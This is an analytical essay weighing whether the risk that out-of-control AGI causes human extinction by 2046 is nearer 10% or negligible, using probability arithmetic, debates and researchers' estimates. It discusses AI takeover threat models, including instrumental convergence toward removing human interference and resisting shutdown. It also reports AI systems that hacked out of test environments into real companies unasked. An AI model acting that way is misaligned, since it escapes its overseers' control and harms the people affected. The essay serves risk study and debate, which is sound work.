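# Is the chance that out-of-control AGI kills everyone within 20 years nearer 10% or negligible?

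## What exactly is being estimated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, including working out how to do tasks that are new to it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines cleverer than people would at some stage take control. In recent years, some AI researchers have put the chance that an AGI beyond human control kills everyone within about 20 years at 10% or more. Others call that chance negligible, meaning too small to affect what anyone should do. A third group thinks nobody can defend any number.

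The question in this form comes from a footnote in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), an online essay addressed to a neuroscientist who also works on AI. The footnote supposes, for the sake of argument, a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths in 20 years, and contrasts it with a "1-in-a-gazillion" chance. The event has several parts, and people who quote numbers for it tend to leave out one or two of them.

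### The event and its deadline

The estimate is the probability that someone builds an AGI, it escapes human control, and everyone dies as a result, all before the end of 2046 (20 years from December 2026).

"General" here refers to the ability to figure things out. *Response to Blake Richards* gives the example of a system with human generality that is asked to predict how a protein folds and has no idea how. It downloads AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts protein shapes, or, if no such program exists, reads the textbooks and invents one. The essay also counts a system that calls on tools, copies of itself and other AIs as a single AGI, so the event being estimated does not require one machine acting alone.

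An AGI is out of control when it pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. This excludes deliberate misuse by people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also separates humans weaponizing powerful AI from humans losing control of it, but then describes a rogue system that develops biological weapons for malicious people, which combines the two. A workable rule is to count the deaths if people could not have called the system off, and to treat them as misuse if people could have but chose to use it instead.

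Extinction means the death of all living humans, or all but a handful. A disaster that killed 7 billion people would not count, although it would be the worst in history. Disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, would not count either if people went on living. The AGI also has to be the cause, so a nuclear war in 2040 that would have broken out anyway is excluded.

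The event counts only if everyone dies within the 20 years. If AGI is first built in 2044, only two years remain for everything else, and if people lose control in 2045 but die out in 2050, the event has not happened within the window. The probability for the window can therefore be very low even if the probability for the century is high. *Munk AI debate* (2023), an essay by the same writer about a public debate on AI risk, says nobody would deny that a giant meteor due in 2123 is an existential threat, and poses the 10% question over 50 years instead of 20. A longer window cannot lower the probability, so a ten-year figure for the same event is a floor for the 20-year figure, and a 50-year figure is a ceiling.

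The estimate should also account for whatever people do to prevent the disaster. *Munk AI debate* attributes some of the confusion in the debate to this point. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. The essay compares this to fires, which seldom spread through cities because fire departments and fire codes exist. An outside observer may fairly report that fires are no great problem in practice, while the fire chief thinks about the danger constantly. Like the observer's report, a plain forecast already includes the effect of prevention, so it can be low because people are working hard to prevent the disaster.

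### How p(doom) came to mean many things

Most of the figures people quote are called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. He was a sceptic, and asked why prophets of doom in general, including the keepers of the Doomsday Clock, had so consistently overestimated p(doom). The term remained shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI.

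The debate reached a wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports over 110 million views of his post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million for a very similar post announcing a resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, but cautions against reading anything into the difference. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep coming across it. This can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones.

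The term "p(doom)" no longer has one meaning. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists several things people use it to mean: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, if it arrives, or the same for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. Academic usage is no more precise. In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories*, Svarc observes that the paper counts AI as destroying humanity even if the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years, or if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

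The best-known figures have this problem too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not involve anybody's death. Axios reported Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction, and a day later Lichtenberg reported it as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. Neither gave a deadline. Hinton has also said that his independent impression is above 50%, and that he comes down to 10% to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. The figure closest to the question here is from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. If he means extinction by an AI that people have lost control of, his 20-year figure must be over 10% as well, but his phrase "AI could kill all humans" could also cover people killing one another with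 AI.

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave very different probabilities for different bad outcomes. He put the chance that AI takes over at 22%, the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The next week, a newspaper headline reported that he saw a 50% chance of doom. Even the 11% estimate differs from the chance that AGI kills everyone within 20 years, since by "most" he meant more than half of humanity, and his period starts when powerful AI is built, whenever that is. He also put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but thought it would be nearer 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

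Confusion over what "doom" means can hide agreement as well as disagreement. A commenter on King's essay imagines two people who both think disempowerment is very likely but aren't very worried about extinction. One gives a p(doom) of 90% and the other 5%, so they conclude that they disagree about the future. They actually differ on the meaning of "doom", and perhaps on whether losing control is acceptable.

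### Probability for something that can happen only once

On one traditional reading, a 10% probability means that the event happens in a tenth of many repeated trials. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer, rejects this reading because humanity has never died out. People who give figures are stating a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten.

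Degrees of belief can still be better or worse. A forecaster is calibrated when about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance happen, about 70% of those she gives a 70% chance happen, and so on. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. Nobody will be left to check this one if everyone dies, and survival to 2047 would be only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who said 10% gave survival a 90% chance, and someone who said one in a million gave it practically 100%, so survival should shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, toward the lower estimate.

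A forecaster's good record on other questions is some evidence for their estimate here, but it is stronger evidence when the estimate is large than when it is tiny. A few hundred forecasts are enough to check whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Distinguishing a true probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand would take tens of thousands of comparable forecasts, and no one has made them.

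Axios quotes Hinton telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". It adds that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas no passenger would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. On the standard theory, this contrast matters less than it seems to, because a 10% that comes from ignorance should carry the same weight in a single decision as one that comes from a well-measured failure rate, though new information would move the ignorant estimate much further. People who say no number can be justified tend to reject the claim that the two should carry the same weight.

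Because the event has parts, its probability is a product. Writing the bar as "given",

P(event) = P(AGI) × P(loss of control | AGI) × P(everyone dies | AGI and loss of control),

with every part inside the window. With figures invented for the arithmetic, 80% × 40% × 30% comes to 9.6%. The factors after the first are conditional probabilities, and one has to take the condition seriously. The 40% is the chance of losing control in a world where AGI has in fact arrived by 2046, however odd that world looks from here, and doubts about whether AGI will come have already had their say in the 80%. Timing links the steps too: an early AGI leaves less time to learn how to control it and more time for things to go wrong before the deadline.

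Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, a very small total also requires at least one of them to be small. If three steps are equally likely, each must have a probability of about 46% for the total to be 10%, or 1% for the total to be one in a million. Someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2046, but puts the overall risk at one in a million, must put the chance that such an AGI escapes control and kills everyone by then at one in 500,000.

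### Two scales for "closer to"

Whether a chance of 0.4% is nearer 10% or negligible depends on what number "negligible" stands for and how distance is measured. Suppose it stands for one in a million, or 0.0001%. Measured by subtraction, the midpoint between that and 10% is about 5%, so 0.4% is much nearer negligible. On a logarithmic scale, which measures distance by ratio, the midpoint is √(0.1 × 0.000001), or about 0.03%. There 0.4% is nearer 10%, because it is 25 times smaller than 10% but 4,000 times larger than one in a million.

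| Chance | Expected deaths, out of 8 billion | Each of three equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 46% |
| 5% (ordinary midpoint) | 400 million | 37% |
| 0.4% | 32 million | 16% |
| 0.03% (logarithmic midpoint) | about 2.5 million | 7% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 8,000 | 1% |

The logarithmic midpoint depends on what "negligible" means, while the ordinary midpoint hardly does. If negligible means one in a thousand, the logarithmic midpoint rises to 1%, and an estimate of 0.4% is now nearer negligible than 10%. If it means exactly zero, there is no logarithmic midpoint, because every positive number is infinitely many times larger than zero. The logarithmic comparison therefore requires a debater who says "negligible" to give a figure.

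The logarithmic scale suits questions about evidence because, by Bayes' rule, a new observation multiplies the odds of an event. The multiplier is the number of times likelier the observation is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Moving somebody from one in a million to 0.4% takes evidence with a combined factor of about 4,000, and moving them from there to 10% takes a further factor of about 28. On a logarithmic scale, 0.4% is therefore most of the way from one in a million to 10%.

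Commenters on King's essay debated much the same point. One objected that if these figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten, almost any of them is compatible with anything from nearly zero to near certainty. Another replied that probability is "a geometric scale, not an additive one", and that an order of magnitude around 10% covers roughly 1% to 50%. The reply is correct if one multiplies and divides the odds by ten. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9; ten times higher is 10 to 9, or 53%, and ten times lower is 1 to 90, or 1.1%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is far above one in a million.

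The ordinary scale suits decisions because expected losses are proportional to probability. A commenter under *Munk AI debate* calculates that even a 0.0001% chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which people would normally be careful about. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the chance at 0.4% should be willing to spend about a twenty-fifth as much on prevention as someone who puts it at 10%, if each unit of spending removes the same share of the risk. That is why 0.4% is so near the bottom of the ordinary scale, but it still means 32 million expected deaths, which few people would call too small to affect what one should do. Whether a probability is negligible in that sense depends on what prevention costs and how much of the risk it removes, and the two midpoints don't include either of these.

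## Why the probability settles more than the choice of example

The contrast between 10% and "1-in-a-gazillion" came out of an argument about which dangers from AI deserve more worry. In 2022 the neuroscientist Blake Richards said on a podcast that he feared people using AI for bad purposes far more than he feared AI "doing its own bad thing". On Twitter, he said he found it funny that anyone worried about superintelligent AI when "dumb AI" already had so much power over people's lives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Response to Blake Richards*.

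Byrnes agreed that misuse, surveillance and inequality are serious problems, but objected to what Richards inferred from them. He imagined two lectures. In one, the speaker asks why anybody worries about future sea-level rise when people are dying of heart disease now, and the audience thinks the speaker is nuts. In the other, the speaker asks why anybody worries about future superintelligence when today's AI is poisoning politics, and the audience nods. Byrnes thinks these are the same argument. Deaths from heart disease are no evidence about how far the sea will rise, and harm from biased algorithms is no evidence about whether an AGI will escape control. If anything, he expects that if one of the two AI problems is serious, the other will be too, because both get worse when nobody can inspect what a large trained model is doing.

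Richards also had a better argument. In a Twitter reply that Byrnes quotes, he said that superintelligence this century is improbable enough, and irresponsible use of dumb AI probable enough, to make the second much more worrying. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, later called extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". These are claims about probability, so they address the right question. But which risk is more worrying depends on each probability multiplied by the size of the harm, so an event that is a hundred times less likely is still the bigger worry if it would be a thousand times worse.

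In his footnote, Byrnes compares the 10% chance of extinction with a certainty that dumb AI will worsen inequality and erode democratic norms within a year. He suspects that the second feels more alarming because of scope neglect, the tendency to react about equally strongly to a harm however many people it affects. He then imagines Richards objecting that the 10% is bonkers, and welcomes the objection because they would finally be arguing about their actual disagreement. Byrnes is not neutral on this question, since his own best guess is much higher than 10%.

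### The Munk debate

The same argument came up a year later, on 22 June 2023, when four AI scientists in Toronto debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila spoke in favour, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against.

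The resolution gives no deadline or probability. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, tabulated the four positions as he understood them. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, LeCun thought it as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, and Mitchell thought it negligible. The table at first gave 10% to 50% for Bengio. He then wrote in to say that this was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI, taken from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, and that it had nothing to do with the chance of catastrophe.

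LeCun's asteroid comparison implies a probability, although people differ on which. Von Wendt reports that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. In the comments under *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes cites an estimate of about 1 in a million over the next century. Even the larger figure is 100,000 times smaller than 10%. The two sides therefore disagreed enormously about the probability, but Byrnes complains that they kept changing the subject to whether language models will lead to AGI, which policies would be good, and which problems deserve attention first.

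Mitchell pressed the last of these points in both her opening and closing statements. She held that AI would not pose such a threat in the foreseeable future, and that even discussing it was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that the distraction argument assumes the resolution is false instead of arguing that it is. If AI has a better than 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, the risk deserves attention even if that takes some attention from other serious problems, but if the chance is negligible, it deserves none, even if nothing else suffers.

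The audience vote did little to settle the matter. Support for the resolution went from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The voting system had broken down, so the organisers polled people by email, and it's unclear how many answered.

In another essay that year, Byrnes compared the two worries about AI to worries about police incompetence and police corruption, which nobody thinks distract from each other. A reader replied that to sceptics, the two worries are more like police corruption and demonic possession. If the newspapers were full of warnings about possessed officers and a journalist asked a police reformer about them, she would naturally say that the demons were a distraction from corruption.

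This is a good defence of the sceptics' behaviour. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary can reasonably resent the time others spend on it. But the reformer's answer is reasonable only because there are no demons, and she can't persuade a believer of that by describing how bad corruption is. Similarly, "distraction" is a fair word for extinction risk once somebody has shown that the risk is tiny. Byrnes suspects that rivalry between the two camps also plays a part, since people tend to be more diplomatic about their allies' odd beliefs. He may be right, but the sceptics' motives don't affect the probability.

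### How low the probability must be to change priorities

Inequality and the erosion of democracy have no death toll, so comparing them with the expected deaths from extinction means asking how many deaths would be equally bad. If the chance of extinction is 10%, anyone who puts the present harms of AI first must think they are at least as bad as 800 million deaths. That figure falls to 8,000 if the chance is one in a million, and many people would accept that the present harms are that bad.

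Most people would change their minds somewhere in between. Someone who considers the present harms as bad as 10 million deaths should switch at a probability of 0.125%, and someone who says 100 million should switch at 1.25%. A disease that kills 10 million people a year, roughly as many as heart disease, would kill 200 million over 20 years, which puts the switching point at 2.5%. Changing the example moves the switching point by a factor of ten or twenty. The probabilities in dispute differ by a factor of 100,000 or more, so for most examples the probability determines the result of the comparison.

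Comparing expected deaths treats a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths as equal to the certain loss of 800 million people. Many would call the 10% chance worse, because extinction would leave no survivors to recover and no later generations.

The size of a problem also isn't enough to decide where to spend the next dollar, because some problems are much cheaper to reduce than others. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion spent on nets would save about 200,000 people, if the programme could grow that far at the same price. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $1 billion on preventing an AI catastrophe would remove a hundredth of the risk.

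| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved per $1 billion | Compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | 40 times as many |
| 1% | 800,000 | 4 times as many |
| 0.25% | 200,000 | the same |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | a 25th as many |
| 0.0001% | 80 | a 2,500th as many |

The weak point is the assumption that the money removes a hundredth of the risk. If it removes only a thousandth, the break-even probability rises from 0.25% to 2.5%, and if it removes a tenth, the break-even probability falls to 0.025%. Across this range, someone who puts the chance at 10% should put prevention ahead of malaria nets, and someone who puts it at one in a million should not. For someone who puts it at about 0.4%, the choice depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

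More drastic measures are justified only if the probability is higher. Suppose that halting AI development for ten years would halve the risk, but would also prevent AI-assisted medicine from saving 100 million lives. The halt is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5%. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why someone can believe the risk is serious without having to support a particular policy. Byrnes makes the same point about alcohol. He thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. At the time of the Munk debate, he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs.

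Monitoring a danger takes little effort, so a much lower probability can justify it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. As a crude benchmark he uses commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that the acceptable risk from an AI that could destroy the species is no higher than this. The comparison is loose because it sets a rate per flight against a chance over 20 years. A passenger who took ten flights in that time would already have run a total risk of about one in a million. However, the AI risk would fall on 8 billion people, most of whom didn't choose to take it.

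Price was responding to a June 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on those who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much more harm than wrongly worrying about it. Dismissing it also takes more confidence than people might expect. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that her reasons for ruling out extinction are sound, and grants that the risk would be 10% if they weren't. Her overall estimate is then at least 1% of 10%, or 0.1%. To get it down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure.

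Price's example of how such confidence can go wrong is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. A very low estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it, though this example doesn't show that people who give low estimates are generally wrong.

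### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities of disaster matter, it may seem that anybody can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet anyway and promises to bring you an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small you think the chance is that he will pay, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

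Richards and colleagues make a similar complaint using Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so the size of the probability stops mattering. They point out that we don't set priorities this way. An asteroid could wipe us out, for instance, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing it.

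They are right about infinite losses, but the calculation above doesn't use one. Eight billion deaths is finite, so a low enough probability makes the expected loss negligible. If "one in a gazillion" means one in a quadrillion (a one followed by 15 zeros), the expected loss is 8 millionths of one death, and nobody should spend a dollar to prevent it. Likewise, we spend little on asteroids because astronomers think an impact is very unlikely, and we would spend a great deal if they announced a 10% chance of one by 2046.

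The problem comes back when one counts people who haven't been born yet. With 100 trillion possible future people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 100 million expected lives lost, and a one-in-a-billion chance still means 100,000. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the answer depends mostly on a guess about how many people the future might hold. This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who says the risk is tiny but should come first anyway. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can argue for putting it first without counting future people.

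Price replies similarly to the mugging objection, saying that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but a mugger could claim 10% too. Price answers this by relying on the expertise of those giving the warning, though he concedes that there are major figures on both sides. So the objection rules out one bad argument for worrying about AI but doesn't settle whether 10% is a reasonable estimate.

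A commenter under *Munk AI debate* tried to settle the question by asking who would bet their life that AGI won't arrive soon. Another thought this was too close to Pascal's mugging, because there are many strange claims people wouldn't bet their lives against. I think the second commenter is right, because refusing to bet your life on something when you have nothing to gain shows only that you aren't certain of it.

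### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Extinction could be a real risk, and talking about it could still harm other causes. Richards and colleagues point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They add that rules designed to stop a rogue AI may get in the way of other goals. For example, restricting the open release of AI models could make it harder to keep the industry transparent and competitive. Byrnes admits that such trade-offs exist, but doubts that the people who call extinction risk a distraction have tried to work them out.

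Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about extinction displaces other worries. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

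The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. Participants rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. They also rated its capability to cause immediate harm higher, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

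One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The p-value was 0.051 after correction for multiple tests, just short of the usual standard for significance. But the rating did not drop in the third and largest experiment; if anything, it rose slightly. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

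This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can give both dangers high ratings, while a minister with one slot in the legislative calendar has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

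Warnings about extinction first became prominent in 2023, and the evidence from that year on whether they drew attention away from present harms is mixed but mostly reassuring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI summit that November were about extreme dangers. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, and funding for work on present harms might have grown even faster.

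### What scenarios are good for

Many people want to hear how AI would kill everyone before they think about probabilities. A commenter on *Munk AI debate* complained that Bengio and Tegmark never gave the audience a clear, step-by-step account. The request is reasonable, because if nobody can describe even one way for something to happen, that is some evidence that it can't. One plausible scenario is enough to answer that objection.

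Describing how an event could happen doesn't show that it is likely. Byrnes gives the example of every human jumping off a cliff at the same moment. It is clear how this would cause extinction, but nobody needs to campaign against it because it isn't going to happen.

The details that make a scenario convincing also make it less probable, because each one has to come true. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that vivid stories make AGI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean AGI poses the greatest risk.

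Scenarios are more useful for finding out where people disagree. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Nielsen (2025) describes a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a deadly virus. Nielsen says he doesn't expect the story to convince anyone, and uses it to work through objections one at a time. One objection is that the developers would train the system to refuse. They might, but other people can remove that training, perhaps cheaply. Another is that nobody really wants to end the world, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. He thinks the best objection is that police, intelligence agencies and controls on laboratory equipment would stop the plot, with help from ASI. A reader can accept all his other replies and still disagree with him about this objection, which identifies what they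 need to argue about.

Nielsen also thinks the usual choice of scenario has misled people. Most discussion is about a superintelligence that goes rogue, and those who find this implausible often conclude that there is no existential risk. He suspects this is especially common with the "paperclip" story, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips destroys humanity in the process. In his view, the underlying danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, whether people or machines use it.

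He is right that ruling out a rogue AI doesn't rule out every AI catastrophe. But much of what remains, including his cultist, is deliberate misuse, which doesn't count towards the chance that out-of-control AGI kills everyone. Someone with good reason to think AI can't escape human control should therefore give that outcome a low probability.

Rejecting the paperclip story alone does not show that the risk is negligible. Suppose the total risk is 10%, divided equally among ten separate ways for an out-of-control AGI to kill everyone. Proving one impossible would still leave 9%. A sceptic could spend years refuting stories like this and hardly change the total, especially since nobody has a complete list.

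It's more efficient to attack a step that many of the stories share. Richards and colleagues do this by arguing that a superintelligence would want to keep us alive because AI depends on people to run its power stations and make its chips. If that dependence lasts until 2046, it undermines every story in which the AI kills us deliberately and expects to survive, whether the weapon is a virus, a nuclear missile or something nobody has thought of.

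## The case for about 10 percent or more

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He gave no probability. Less than two hours later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on getting AI systems to aim at what their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade.

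In Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, the researcher says that the estimate is his own and doesn't concern present models, whose risk he calls low. He is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, where he said that today's models might do a lot of damage to infrastructure but aren't intelligent enough to cause extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

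Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which suggests that his figure is mainly about AI that people can't control, not about people killing one another with AI. If so, his 20-year figure must also be over 10%. It would be over 19% if the second decade were as dangerous as the first, but people who had kept superintelligence under control for several years might be fairly safe afterwards.

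Several colleagues agreed with him. Samuel Marks leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects more replies. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes, but said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction.

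These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere and fairly common inside the laboratories. But we can't infer much from them about how large the risk is, because most respondents gave no number and people who disagreed had less reason to reply.

### The argument behind the number

The posts are too short to contain much of an argument. The people who make the argument at length would put it roughly like this:

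1. AGI is feasible soon, and superintelligence would probably follow quickly.
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build it, so somebody will.
3. Nobody knows how to give such a system reliable aims.
4. An AI with aims of its own would achieve more of them if people couldn't interfere.

They conclude that there is a substantial chance that people lose control of such an AI and that it kills everyone.

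**AGI is feasible soon.** *The Problem*, an essay presenting the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In Go, for example, programs went from losing to professionals to beating the best of them in little more than a year. In CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, which may not have to be all of them. But AI may take longer to master science than Go, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself overnight, while a chemist has to wait for the reaction to finish.

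**There are strong incentives to build AGI.** Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe they have to build AGI first because nobody else will act responsibly. If every laboratory reasons this way, they will all race even if they would all prefer to slow down. This is probably the premise that politics could change most quickly. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days of Coxon's post, the leaders of rival laboratories agreed that it was time to slow down. But it also reports that President Trump called a "strong and smart" president the only guardrail the country needs, and that China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering. Coxon is optimistic about agreements between American companies but doesn't think the world is on track to prevent a global race.

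**Nobody knows how to give AGI reliable aims.** Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on their tests, rather than writing in its aims, and a system could behave well on the tests for more than one reason. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* quotes Marks as saying that current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also points out that systems from several developers recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to. These incidents show that training leaves some dangerous behaviour in place, but they are weaker evidence that a future system would have lasting aims of its own and pursue them against everyone's wishes.

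**An out-of-control AGI would gain by removing human interference.** An AI whose aim is to find as many prime numbers as possible would find more if it stopped people, even if it had nothing against them. They might switch it off, give it a different aim, or build a rival AI that competes for the same computers. They also use land and electricity that could go to more computers. This is an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, in which very different final aims lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

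I think this premise is sound, but it isn't enough to show that AI would cause extinction. An AI no more capable than its makers might lose a fight with them, and so would do better to cooperate. Even one that could win might find it easier to lock people out of its computers than to kill them all. The argument therefore also has to assume either that the AI is so capable that killing everyone would take very little effort, or that its other projects would kill us as a side effect. That is why Hubinger and MIRI talk mostly about superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI by 2046 but thinks superintelligence will take much longer can accept all four premises and still give a low probability of extinction.

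### The argument from uncertainty

Nobody can prove these premises, but supporters of the argument say proof isn't necessary. They argue that if the future is very uncertain, anyone who puts the risk below 1% needs a good reason to be so confident.

Suppose the event has four steps: AGI arrives in time, its aims go wrong, people lose control of it, and everyone dies as a result. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To get below 1% with four equally likely steps, a sceptic must be at least 68% sure that each step won't happen, even if the earlier ones have. Alternatively, she can be 99% sure that one of the steps won't happen, whatever she thinks about the others.

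*The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A commenter objects that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any one of them is very small.

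The commenter ignores most of the relevant evidence by treating the 2020s like the 1820s. That would be right if we knew nothing special about this decade, but several companies are trying to build superintelligence right now. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that executives at OpenAI and Nvidia have already announced an "AGI era", though they may be exaggerating or using a loose definition of AGI.

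A more serious worry is that the same reasoning would assign a substantial probability to far-fetched dangers. Suppose someone warns that aliens will exterminate us by 2046. Aliens would have to be near enough to reach us, decide to come, be hostile, and win. If we give each step an even chance because we can't rule it out, the risk is also 6%, but hardly anyone thinks we should prepare for that.

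Treating 50% as the default probability for anything we don't know is a mistake, because the result then depends on how we divide up the story. Two steps at 50% each give a risk of 25%, and seven give 0.8%, although we haven't learned anything new. We can also think something is very unlikely without being able to rule it out.

The argument from uncertainty is more convincing when there is evidence for each step. Astronomers have searched for signs of aliens for decades and found none, which is a good reason to give the first step of the alien story a very low probability. For AI, there is evidence in favour of several steps. The systems are improving quickly, companies are competing to build better ones, and the people responsible for aligning them say they don't know how. The evidence is weakest for the last step, that losing control would kill everyone. A sceptic who can show that this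 step is very unlikely before 2046 can justify an estimate below 1%, however uncertain she is about the other steps. So the sceptic has to explain her low estimate, but the argument from uncertainty can't establish 10% by itself.

It also counts against extreme pessimism. If extinction requires four equally likely steps, each must be more than 97% likely for the overall probability to exceed 90%. If the future is too uncertain for a sceptic to be 99% sure that we will survive, a pessimist needs an equally good reason to be 90% sure that we won't.

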